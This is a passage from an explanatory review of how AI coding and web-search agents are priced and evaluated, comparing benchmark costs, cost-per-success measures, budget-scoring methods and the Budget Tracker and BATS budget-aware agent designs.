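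Most of the money went on failure. Every model spent between 83% and 99% of its total on tasks it never solved. Spending also came late and success came early:

| Hour of the run | Share of spending | Share of solved tasks | Spending per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | $90 |
| Second | 31% | 21% | not given |
| Third | 51% | 21% | $708 |

The growing history explains much of this. If every run lasted three hours, the history grew steadily and the provider charged full price for all of it, the first, second and third hours would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of the spending, which is close to the measured shares. Li and colleagues calculated costs at full price, and they note that caching would narrow the gap between the first hour and the third. If caching made every hour equally expensive, a success in the third hour would cost just under three times as much as one in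 the first, instead of eight times as much.

Stopping Astra earlier would have reduced its cost far more than its score. It solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the first hour (the checkpoint count is one lower than the final count). If about 18% of its spending also fell in that hour, the share for all the models combined, a one-hour limit would have cut its bill from roughly $30,600 to $5,500. That is about $160 per solved task, the same as Sol's cost per solved task over the full three hours. The estimate assumes that Astra would have worked the same way under a shorter limit.

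A one-hour limit would have been much harder on slower models. Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of two hours for the tasks it solved and would have fallen from fourth place to ninth.

The reported costs for Astra and Sol also call for some caution. Astra used 39.4 million tokens per task, which would cost $394 at its input price of $10 per million, almost exactly the published figure. Sol used 33.5 million tokens per task. Artificial Analysis listed its input price as $4 per million in September 2026, so each task would cost at least $134, about twice the $67.60 that Li and colleagues report. They may have used a different price for Sol. At the September prices, Astra would cost about three times as much as Sol, rather than the six times that the published figures imply.

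Caching would lower both bills. OpenAI charges 90% less than Astra's standard input price for text read from the cache and 25% more for text written to it. If 90% of Astra's tokens came from the cache, its cost per task would fall from $397 to about $85, ignoring the higher price of output tokens.

### Costs in real user sessions

Benchmark tasks may not resemble what people ask agents to do. Arena, a company that runs public comparisons of AI models, measures cost in real sessions in which users bring their own work, and randomly assigns a model to each session. Random assignment matters because users who choose their own models might save hard tasks for the expensive ones. Arena scores each model on signals such as whether users approve the result, whether they praise it or complain, and whether the agent fixes mistakes they point out.

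Arena calculates costs by dividing each session into tasks and counting at most the first three. Later tasks cost more because the agent carries a longer history, and users stay longer with models they like. Without this limit, a good model could look expensive just because people kept using it.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covers about a million sessions and 69 models. The six agents below are among the fifteen on its cost frontier, with their effort settings in brackets.

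| Agent | Coding Index | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | $8.60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | $2.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) | 1,190 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | 1,034 | $0.01 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points and costs almost four times as much as the model in second place. But the index combines several signals, and on task completion alone Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max), at $8.38 per task, is slightly ahead of Fable. Users who only want the task finished have little reason to pay more for Fable, though it might be worth the price to those who also care how well the agent takes corrections.

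These costs are medians, so half of all tasks cost more, and some may cost much more. A company that multiplied the median by its number of tasks would probably underestimate its bill.

### When the most expensive agent is the best

HAL's main finding therefore no longer holds everywhere. Results from four leaderboards in 2026 split evenly:

| Leaderboard | Date | Best agent, cost per task | Most expensive agent, cost per task |
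|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | July | Grok 4.5, about $11 | GPT-5.4, about $26 |
| Agent Arena, all tasks | August | Claude Opus 5 (High), $1.78 | Claude Opus 5 (Max), $3.31 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | October | GPT-6 Astra, $397 | GPT-6 Astra, $397 |
| Agent Arena, coding | November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), $33.11 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), $33.11 |

The July figures come from the first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which had 46 tasks and a 90-minute limit. The August figures come from Arena (2026), and the Arena rows compare only the fifteen highest-ranked agents. On Arena, Claude Opus 5 cost almost twice as much at maximum effort as at high effort and scored slightly lower.

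Two pairs of results are weak evidence that the best agent became the most expensive one during the autumn, because the answer depends heavily on which models are tested. In July, the most expensive model was an older one that newer models had overtaken. In October, Li and colleagues tested no Claude models. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1, cost about 40% less, and used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. A model that is expensive on one leaderboard can therefore be inexpensive on another.

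The difficulty of the tasks matters too. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first out of 16 entries. It solved 84% of the 555 tasks for a total of $16.12, not counting the cost of the models that played the customers and graded the answers. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the same model cost an average of $37.31 per task and solved a fifth of them. As on HumanEval, easy tasks leave an expensive agent little room to do better. In an extreme case, *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent now completes 97.7% of the tasks on an office-work benchmark.

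The most expensive model did poorly on the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which was also hard, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In *BixBench3* (2026), a set of 20 large biology problems, average cost per task ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 across models. Models that cost more tended to score higher, but the most expensive one did not score highest.

HAL's other finding, that few agents are on the frontier, has held up better. Nine of 49 models were on it in Arena's August ranking, and 15 of the 59 with enough cost data were on it in November. Among November's top fifteen agents, Claude Fable 5.1 ($16.98) and GPT-6 Astra ($13.43) were the second and third most expensive, but both ranked below Claude Opus 5.5 ($8.60). So even when the most expensive agent is the best, most other expensive agents are no better than some cheaper ones. The cheapest agents are not always good value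 either. In *RealClawBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real developers' sessions, the two cheapest models trailed the best by more than 20 points, while several mid-priced models were on the frontier.

The frontier also changes with the definition of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports costs for 18 models that attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at 12.7 cents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. But some users need an agent that succeeds every time. Astra rose to second and Sol fell to third when the models were ranked by total spending divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts.

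### Why a cost table cannot say what more money would buy

Readers cannot tell from these tables whether a larger budget would help their own agents, because a run's cost and its success both depend on how the run went.

On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it did not. The unsolved runs cost more because failing kept them running. When an agent declares that it has finished, the benchmark's software checks the work and sends the agent back if the work falls short. Solved runs can therefore stop early, while most unsolved ones continue until time runs out.

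Across models, however, those that used more tokens were more accurate on six of HAL's nine benchmarks. As with the Codex scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a stronger agent may use more tokens because it gets further and so has more work to do. Giving a weaker model more tokens would not necessarily make it as accurate.

Hard tasks also make the link between cost and success difficult to interpret, because they take more work and fail more often. Suppose an agent spends $1 on each easy task and solves 90% of them, and spends $5 on each hard task and solves 20%. Its cheap runs succeed far more often than its expensive ones. But if its owner capped every run at $1, the agent would still solve 90% of the easy tasks and might solve none of the hard ones.

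Limits on time or spending hide how some runs would have ended. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure that cost roughly as much as the limit allows, even if the agent would have succeeded ten minutes later. In tests by Li and colleagues, 42% of the successes came after the first hour, so a one-hour limit would have recorded them as failures. A three-hour limit presumably misses other successes.

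Some runs are cheap for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when a provider temporarily refuses requests because an agent has sent too many, a badly written agent may stop without reporting an error, and the benchmark records a wrong answer. They also found eight cases in which agents on a web-research benchmark came across the correct answers online. Looking up an answer may well be cheaper than doing the research, but the cost of such a run doesn't measure what the research would cost.

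Arena assigns models at random, which removes one of these problems because no model gets more than its share of hard tasks. Its results can show how cost and quality change when a user switches models. They do not show what the same agent would do with more or less money, because Arena does not vary the budget of any one model.

Comparisons of effort settings come closer to testing the effect of a budget, because they change how much one model reasons on the same tasks. But the tester chooses a setting rather than an amount of money, and the agent still determines what it spends. Measuring the effect of a budget requires setting it beforehand and running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it.

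## Dollars, tokens or calls: choosing the measure of cost

The unit used to set a budget or compare agents' spending can change which agent looks best. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 reached the dollar frontier in only one of eight benchmarks, but Kapoor and colleagues found it on the token frontier in three. The difference reflects the model's high price per token.

### The same runs in dollars and in tokens

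Newer models show the same effect more strongly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, ran 30 commercial models and 12 locally hosted ones in a single scaffold, on 233 tasks taken from 22 existing benchmarks. These are six of the commercial models on the 162 text tasks:

| Model | Average score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.2% | 313,000 | $0.100 |
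| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 345,000 | $0.654 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.6% | 119,000 | $0.207 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 77.4% | 130,000 | $0.009 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 75.5% | 291,000 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 76,000 | $0.017 |

Astra used 10% more tokens than Sol but cost 6.5 times as much. Its input and output prices are five times Sol's, so with 10% more tokens it would cost 5.5 times as much. The rest of the difference probably comes from cached text, for which Astra's price is ten times Sol's.

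Among the commercial models, the token frontier consists of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sol. If users can split tasks between models, the dollar frontier consists of MiMo-V2.5, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Sol. Only Sol is on both frontiers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro and uses slightly fewer tokens, but it costs about 23 times as much.

On the 71 tasks that include images or other media, Astra scored higher than Sol with fewer tokens, at 78.0% with 281,000 tokens per task compared with 75.7% with 338,000. But Astra cost $0.544 per task and Sol $0.096, so a buyer choosing Astra would pay about $19 more for each gain in score equal to one full task.

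### What each unit is good for

Dollars are a good measure for buyers, who have to pay the bill whatever the reason for its size. They are less useful for tracking whether agents are becoming more efficient. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, so a run that once cost $10 would now cost $2, even if it were identical. Measured in dollars, the agent would seem five times more efficient, even though it used the same number of tokens.

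Tokens are therefore better for comparisons over time, especially between versions of one agent on the same model. They are a rougher measure across models, because models split text into tokens differently and need different amounts of computation per token. A single total also combines tokens with very different prices. Sol's output tokens cost 100 times as much as its cached input tokens, so 300,000 tokens could cost anything from 3 cents to $3.

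A low token count can also be a sign of failure. The strongest local model on *OmniStepBench*, Qwen3.6-27B, used only 62,000 tokens per text task and scored 61.8%. Many runs by local models were short because they stopped before finishing the task.

Tool calls are the natural unit for limiting what an agent does to the outside world. A company may want to cap how many emails an agent sends or how often it queries a customer database, and neither limit can be expressed in tokens. But the number of calls is a poor guide to what a run costs. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured calls, tokens and dollars on 161 office and service tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer tool calls per run than Claude Opus 4.6 (11.6 compared with 14.0) but used twice as many tokens (227,000 compared with 114,000). It still cost less, at $0.51 per run compared with $0.63.

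Counting model calls can rank agents differently from counting input tokens. In tests of software agents with the model Qwen3-32B, the scaffold Agentless made about four times as many model calls as OpenHands but read less than a tenth as many input tokens. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of short prompts, while OpenHands resends a growing history.

### Cost per success

A buyer who wants one number for cost and accuracy can use cost per success, or spending per solved task. Ye and colleagues use a stricter version for users who need consistent results. They ran every task three times and counted it as solved only if all three runs passed:

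**cost per reliably solved task = 3 × cost per run ÷ share of tasks solved in all three runs**

For Claude Opus 4.6, this gives 3 × $0.63 ÷ 0.708 = $2.67.

| Model | Cost per run | Solved in all three runs | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
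| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |

The factor of three comes from testing for reliability. A user who gives Opus each task once would pay $0.63 ÷ 0.708, or $0.89, per task that it solves reliably. The factor does not affect the ranking, but it makes these figures look high compared with an ordinary cost per success from another benchmark.

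Which model is cheaper depends on how success is defined. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, and by that measure Gemini is cheaper, at $1.89 per solved task compared with $2.34 for Opus. Opus is slightly cheaper if a task counts as solved only when all three runs succeed.

By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash is the best value in the table, at 31 cents per reliably solved task compared with 58 cents for GLM 5 Turbo. But Flash failed at least once on more than half the tasks. Running 100 tasks three times each would cost $15 with Flash and reliably solve about 48 of them. GLM would cost $33 and solve about 57, so the additional tasks would cost about $2 each. Moving from GLM to Opus would solve about 14 more, at roughly $11 each. Someone who values a reliably solved task at $5 should therefore choose GLM, even though its cost per success is almost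 twice that of Flash.

An agent can have a low cost per success even if it can't solve any hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. A cheap agent spends 5 cents on each task and solves all the easy ones but none of the hard ones, so its cost per success is 10 cents. A stronger agent spends 60 cents on each task and solves all the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, so its cost per success is 67 cents. The cheap agent looks nearly seven times better by this measure, but spending more on it would not solve any of the hard tasks.

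If the user can check the results, it is best to use both agents. Trying the cheap agent first and giving its 50 failures to the stronger one would cost $35 and solve 90 tasks, at 39 cents per solved task.

### Pricing each problem separately

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success for each problem, then averages the results. A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass for it, so the average doesn't hide failures on hard tasks. Pooling the problems before dividing can give a very different figure. Suppose an agent spends $1 per attempt, always solves one problem, and solves another 10% of the time. One attempt at each costs $2 and yields 1.1 successes on average, or $1.82 per success. Dividing separately for each problem gives $1 and $10, an average of $5.50. The lower figure suits someone who wants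 as many successes as possible, and the higher one suits someone who needs both problems solved.

A single problem that no model can solve would make the average cost infinite, so the Stanford group adds a human expert as a fallback. They estimate the expert's cost by multiplying the time a qualified person would need by an hourly rate, and they assume the expert is almost always right. They use the cheapest option for each problem and call the result the frontier cost-of-pass.

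They applied this to language models answering questions, not to agents with tools, but the results show how the best choice depends on the task. Each figure is the average cost per problem when a buyer can use either that model or an expert:

| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond (expert science) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
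| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

Erol and colleagues found that Llama is about 400 times cheaper than o1 at addition but over five times more expensive on AIME, because a buyer using Llama has to hire an expert for most of the problems. They also found that common ways of spending more computation, such as taking a majority vote among several answers, were rarely worth their cost.

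The framework makes two generous assumptions. It picks the cheapest option for each problem after the results are known, whereas a real buyer has to guess, and it leaves out the cost of checking each answer. The estimates also need many attempts per problem. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, which makes its cost-of-pass appear infinite.

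### Scoring a range of budgets

A developer may not know what budget users will set. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores agents over a range of budgets. It tests five scaffolds with three inexpensive models on 50 software issues from SWE-bench Verified.

For each agent, they plot the share of issues it solved within a given number of tokens per issue, up to 2 million. They then divide the area under this curve by the largest possible area. An issue solved with 500,000 tokens therefore counts as 0.75, and one solved with almost none counts as nearly 1. The result is the share of issues the agent would solve, on average, if the budget per issue were equally likely to be any amount up to 2 million tokens.

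If every solved issue falls within the cap, the area has a simple formula:

**score = share solved × (1 − average tokens per solved issue ÷ cap)**

Agentless with Qwen3-32B solved 48% of the issues and used an average of 54,400 tokens per solved issue. Its score is 48% × (1 − 54,400 ÷ 2,000,000) = 46.7%, which matches the published figure.

Fan and colleagues calculate similar scores for dollars, with a cap of $1, and for CPU time and inference time, with a cap of 30 minutes. CPU time is the time the scaffold spends on local work such as running tests, and inference time is the time the model spends responding. The table shows the results with Qwen3-32B, and its last column is each scaffold's average token use divided by the share of issues it solved.

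| Scaffold | Issues solved | Token score | Dollar score | CPU-time score | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48% | 46.7% | 47.1% | 30.3% | 140,000 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 37.9% | 200,000 |
| OpenHands | 34% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 1,040,000 |
| Agentless-Mini | 28% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 155,000 |
| SWE-agent | 28% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 1,720,000 |

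Agentless ranks first on tokens and dollars but third on CPU time, behind AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. It writes many candidate repairs and runs tests on them, which took an average of 12 minutes of CPU time per issue. Fan and colleagues turned off parallel processing to make the times comparable, so a user who ran the tests in parallel would wait less. With 50 issues, one more success raises a score by at most two points, and the small gaps in the table could easily be due to chance.

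Some of the other changes in ranking are doubtful because the scores do not match the published averages. OpenHands averaged 211,000 tokens per solved issue, which should give it a token score of about 30% and put it third instead of fourth. Agentless falls to third on inference time, with a score of 29.9%, but its average of 151 seconds per solved issue implies a score of about 44%, which would put it first. The averages do support the changes in ranking under CPU time.

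A more basic limitation of the area is that it ignores tokens spent on failed issues. SWE-agent with GPT-4o mini used an average of 8.9 million tokens on each issue it failed to solve, and cutting those runs short would not have raised its score. Tokens per success includes those tokens, and comes to about 82 million for that agent, compared with 1.7 million for SWE-agent with Qwen3-32B.

Raising the cap also makes cost matter less. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at 5 cents each and another solves 60% at 50 cents each. With a $1 cap, the cheaper agent scores 38% and the more accurate one 30%, but with a $5 cap they score 39.6% and 54%. In the SWE-Effi results, the $1 cap is so far above the cost of most successes that three of the five dollar scores are within a percentage point of the share of tasks solved.

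Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own cap, but it doesn't show how an agent would work if it were given a smaller budget at the start.

### What a reader needs to reproduce a cost figure

A cost figure needs the date and source of its prices. Fan and colleagues used prices from 11 July 2025 and chose the cheapest provider listed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. They ran two of their models through other companies, so their dollar costs are not necessarily what they paid. Their appendix lists a higher price for Llama's input ($0.38 per million tokens) than for its output ($0.12), which is unusual and may be a mistake. Based on their published token counts, an average OpenHands run with Llama costs 34 cents at the printed prices and 11 cents if the two are swapped.

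The exact model also matters, because a later run at the same listed price may be testing a different one. Kapoor and colleagues found that the provider Together AI had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter's default settings could also send successive requests to copies of a model whose weights were stored at different precisions.

Caching can change a bill more than the choice of model does. *OmniStepBench* uses a formula with four kinds of token:

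**cost = input × input price + output × output price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price**

The published averages imply that Astra cost $1.90 per million tokens, although uncached input costs $10 and cached input $1. At least 90% of its tokens must therefore have come from the cache. Without caching, the average text task would have cost at least $3.45 instead of $0.65.

Researchers should also include failed runs and say how they counted them. OpenHands with Llama used an average of 238,000 tokens on the issues it solved and 1,068,000 on those it did not. It solved 20% of the issues, so it averaged 902,000 tokens over all runs, or 4.5 million per solved issue. Counting only the successful runs would understate the tokens used per solved issue by a factor of 19.

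Finally, cost figures need error bars as much as accuracy figures do. Ye and colleagues ran each task three times and reported how much the scores varied, but they gave only averages for cost. Even runs with the same setup can use different numbers of tokens, and a few very long runs can account for most of the total.

Uncertainty about accuracy alone can make cost per success imprecise. SWE-agent with Qwen3-32B solved 28% of 50 issues, with a standard error of about six percentage points, and used 1.7 million tokens per success. Moving the success rate up or down by one standard error gives a range of 1.4 to 2.2 million. To include variation in cost too, an evaluator can repeatedly draw a random sample of tasks from the results, keeping each task's cost and outcome together, and recalculate the ratio each time. This resampling estimates how much the result depends on the benchmark's choice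 of tasks, but measuring how much an agent varies on the same tasks requires repeated runs.

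## Showing agents their remaining tool calls

A budget can cut an agent's run short, but it can't otherwise affect the agent unless the agent knows about it. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a comparison of the same web-search agents with and without a running display of their remaining tool calls. The display, called Budget Tracker, raised accuracy in every equal-budget comparison, and they built a larger system, BATS, around it. A later test by another group found almost no benefit on a different kind of task.

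### The problem in formal terms

Liu and colleagues look for the agent design that achieves:

**the highest expected accuracy over questions *x*, subject to *cᵢ*(*x*) ≤ *bᵢ* for every tool *i* and every question *x***

Here *cᵢ* and *bᵢ* are again the calls made to tool *i* and the calls allowed. The limit applies to each question separately, so an agent cannot use calls left over from easy questions on hard ones. The formula does not penalize calls within the limit, so an agent that uses 90 calls ranks equal to one that uses 10 if both are equally accurate. The group therefore measures cost separately, after the run.

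The budget limits tool calls rather than tokens because calls determine how much outside information an agent can gather, and because a sensible token limit is hard to guess for a task with many steps. Each search query or web page counts as one call, even when the agent sends several in a single request.

### What agents do without the display

Most of the tests use BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard web-research questions. The earlier figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched hardly more with a budget of 100 than with 30, come from this benchmark.

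| Model | Budget per tool | Searches | Questions that reached the search limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 14.0 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.9 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

These agents unsurprisingly did not adapt to their budgets, since their prompts did not mention them. Flash searched more at higher budgets, but probably only because the lower limits had interrupted many of its runs.

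The agents stopped early. With a budget of 100 searches, Pro typically finished with about 86 left, although it answered only one question in eight correctly. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent either settles on an answer that looks good enough or concludes that it is stuck. On BrowseComp-ZH, a similar Chinese benchmark, Pro opened fewer than 0.1 web pages per question, and its accuracy stayed at 30.7% for every budget of 30 or more.

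### How Budget Tracker works

Budget Tracker changes only the prompt and requires no training. After every tool result, the scaffold adds a short block listing, for each tool, how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The block ends with the sentence "Make the best use of the available resources."

The instructions at the start of the run also include rules for four levels of remaining budget:

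| Budget left | Searches | Web pages | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries at once | up to 2–3 | explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | settle the main uncertainties |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | at most 1 | check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 query or page in total, only if essential | (same allowance) | finish, answering "None" if still unsure and out of calls |

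The agent must also justify its choice of tools by the budget it has left.

Because the levels are percentages, the number of searches it takes to change level depends on the budget. A first batch of four queries moves the agent to the second level if the budget is 10, but with a budget of 100 the agent stays on the top level until it has made more than 30 searches. A typical run by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the display ends after 14. So in many runs with large budgets, the numbers may change while the advice stays the same. In those runs, Budget Tracker mostly just repeats the advice to search widely and read more pages.

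### Results on web search

With a budget of 100 calls per tool, showing agents their remaining calls raised accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, HLE-Search, consists of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require a search. Each accuracy figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | BrowseComp, without → with | BrowseComp-ZH, without → with | HLE-Search, without → with |
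|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points. On HLE-Search, 2.5 points is five questions. But scores rose in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if the display had no effect.

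Liu and colleagues also report that Budget Tracker cuts costs by 31.3% at similar accuracy. That figure compares an agent that has the display and a budget of 10 with an agent that has no display and a budget of 100. At the same budget of 10, the display made the agent more accurate and more expensive:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
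|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display, budget 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| Display, budget 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |
| No display, budget 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |

The agent with the display is about as accurate as the one with ten times the budget and costs less, so the agent with the larger budget is no longer on the Pareto frontier. But a developer who already enforces a limit of 10 calls would pay 31% more per question after adding the display, which works out to about 64 cents for each additional correct answer.

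Most of the added cost probably comes from reading pages. At a budget of 10, the agent with the display made only 8% more searches but opened 80% more pages, and every page adds tokens. Liu and colleagues see the shift towards reading as a sign of better judgement, since full pages contain details that search results leave out. But the agent may just be following its instructions, which recommend opening up to three pages at a time.

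The price of a search affects the comparison too. The group priced each search or page at a tenth of a cent. At the one cent per search that OpenAI and Anthropic charge, an agent with a budget of 10 would cost about 12.3 cents per question without the display and 14.4 cents with it. The display would still raise the cost per question, but it would slightly lower the cost per correct answer, from $1.19 to $1.13.

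The group also tried to make the agents use more of their budgets. Whenever an agent proposed an answer, the scaffold sent a message saying that some of the tool budget remained and that the agent should explore other sources. The plain ReAct agent improved at first but eventually refused to search further. The agent with Budget Tracker was more accurate at equal budgets and kept improving for longer. The plain agent was also told that it had calls left, but not how many, so the advantage must come from the exact numbers or the strategy advice.

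### Customer service and coding

Liu and colleagues then tested the display on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests by talking to a simulated user and calling tools. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 retail tasks with one overall limit on tool calls. Each agent attempted every task four times.

| Budget | Average success, without → with | Solved in all four attempts, without → with | Tool calls, without → with | Cost in cents, without → with |
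|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.8% → 55.5% | 21.9% → 27.2% | 6.29 → 5.38 | 2.64 → 2.72 |
| 30 | 59.0% → 61.4% | 26.3% → 28.9% | 6.59 → 6.66 | 2.89 → 3.00 |
| 50 | 59.0% → 63.2% | 26.3% → 36.0% | 6.59 → 6.82 | 2.89 → 3.04 |

At the tightest budget, the agent that could see its remaining tool calls made fewer calls and succeeded more often. It still cost slightly more, perhaps because the count added text to its prompts.

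The results at larger budgets are harder to trust. Agents used fewer than seven calls on average, so budgets of 30 and 50 should be almost equivalent, and without the display the results were identical. But when agents saw their remaining calls, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 28.9% at a budget of 30 to 36.0% at 50, a difference of eight tasks. Either seeing a budget of 50 instead of 30 makes agents much more consistent, or chance can produce differences of this size.

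The largest effect was in coding. The group ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold for software tasks, on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Budget | Issues solved | Tool calls | Cost per issue | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5 cents | 50 cents |
| No display | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4 cents | 38 cents |
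| No display | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6 cents | 34 cents |
| Display | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9 cents | 34 cents |
| Display | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3 cents | 33 cents |

At 50 calls, the display raised the share of issues solved by 18.6 points at almost the same cost, a gain far too large to be chance on 500 issues. But the cap was unusually tight for this agent. Without the display, raising the cap from 50 to 60 calls increased the share solved by 16.4 points and the average run by 4.7 calls. No run can add more than ten calls, so at least 47% of the runs must have needed more than 50, assuming the agent otherwise worked the same way.

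The display may therefore have helped mainly by getting the agent to submit its repair before the cap ended the run. A run that submits on call 49 uses almost as many calls as one cut off at call 50, which would explain why the averages barely differ. The gain also shrank to 7 points when the cap was 70 calls, which fewer runs would have reached.

That would still help anyone who has to keep a tight cap. Those who can change the cap could instead raise it to 70 without the display, which gives a solve rate 7.6 points higher than with the display at a cap of 50, at the same cost per solved issue.

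### How BATS plans and checks its work

BATS, short for Budget Aware Test-time Scaling, adds a planner and a verifier to Budget Tracker. Both are prompts to the same kind of model, with no additional training.

The planner first sorts the clues in the question into exploration clues, which can produce candidates, and verification clues, which are useful only for checking them. An invented example is the question "Which novelist trained as a chemist, was born in the 1930s and thanked a lighthouse keeper in the preface to a first book?" The profession and the decade are exploration clues, because a search on them can return a list of names. The lighthouse keeper is a verification clue. Searching for it first might find the answer immediately, but it could just as easily use up the budget and find nothing.

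The agent then writes a plan as a branching checklist. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records the searches and pages that step used. In the example, one step might be to list chemists who became novelists, with a separate branch for each promising name. The agent adds and revises steps as it learns more, but it never deletes a step it has carried out, so it can see which searches have already failed. The remaining budget determines how many branches the agent explores and how thoroughly it checks them.

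When the agent proposes an answer, the verifier goes through the clues one at a time and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify so far. It then chooses one of three actions:

- **Success:** the answer satisfies every clue.
- **Continue:** a few clues remain unverified, the approach looks sound and there is enough budget to check them.
- **Pivot:** the answer contradicts a clue, the approach has reached a dead end or too little budget remains to finish it.

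The verifier should choose to continue if the novelist fits the first two clues but the agent has not found the preface, and to pivot if the novelist was born in 1925. Either way, it also summarizes what the agent tried, why that failed and what to do next. The summary can replace the full history, which keeps later prompts short.

When an answer passes verification, BATS stores it and begins a new attempt with the calls that remain. It stops when the budget for either tool runs out. A judge model then picks the best of the verified answers. If no answer passed verification, BATS returns the last one proposed.

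### What BATS gains and what it costs

With a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS clearly beat the plain ReAct agent on every benchmark:

| Model | BrowseComp, ReAct → BATS | BrowseComp-ZH, ReAct → BATS | HLE-Search, ReAct → BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 24.6% | 31.5% → 46.0% | 20.5% → 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 14.3% | 26.5% → 34.3% | 14.7% → 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 41.5% | 20.5% → 29.0% |

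OpenAI's Deep Research, which OpenAI trained specifically for such tasks, scored 51.5% on BrowseComp.

BATS and the ReAct agent had the same budget, but BATS used far more of it. On BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS averaged 87.3 searches and 13.6 pages per question and cost about $1.10. The ReAct agent averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 pages and cost about 10 cents. BATS doubled the accuracy for eleven times the money. Each correct answer cost about $4.50 with BATS and 79 cents with ReAct, and each correct answer BATS added beyond ReAct's total cost more than $8. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which compares planning methods under hard budgets, also finds that BATS can improve performance but needs far more computation.

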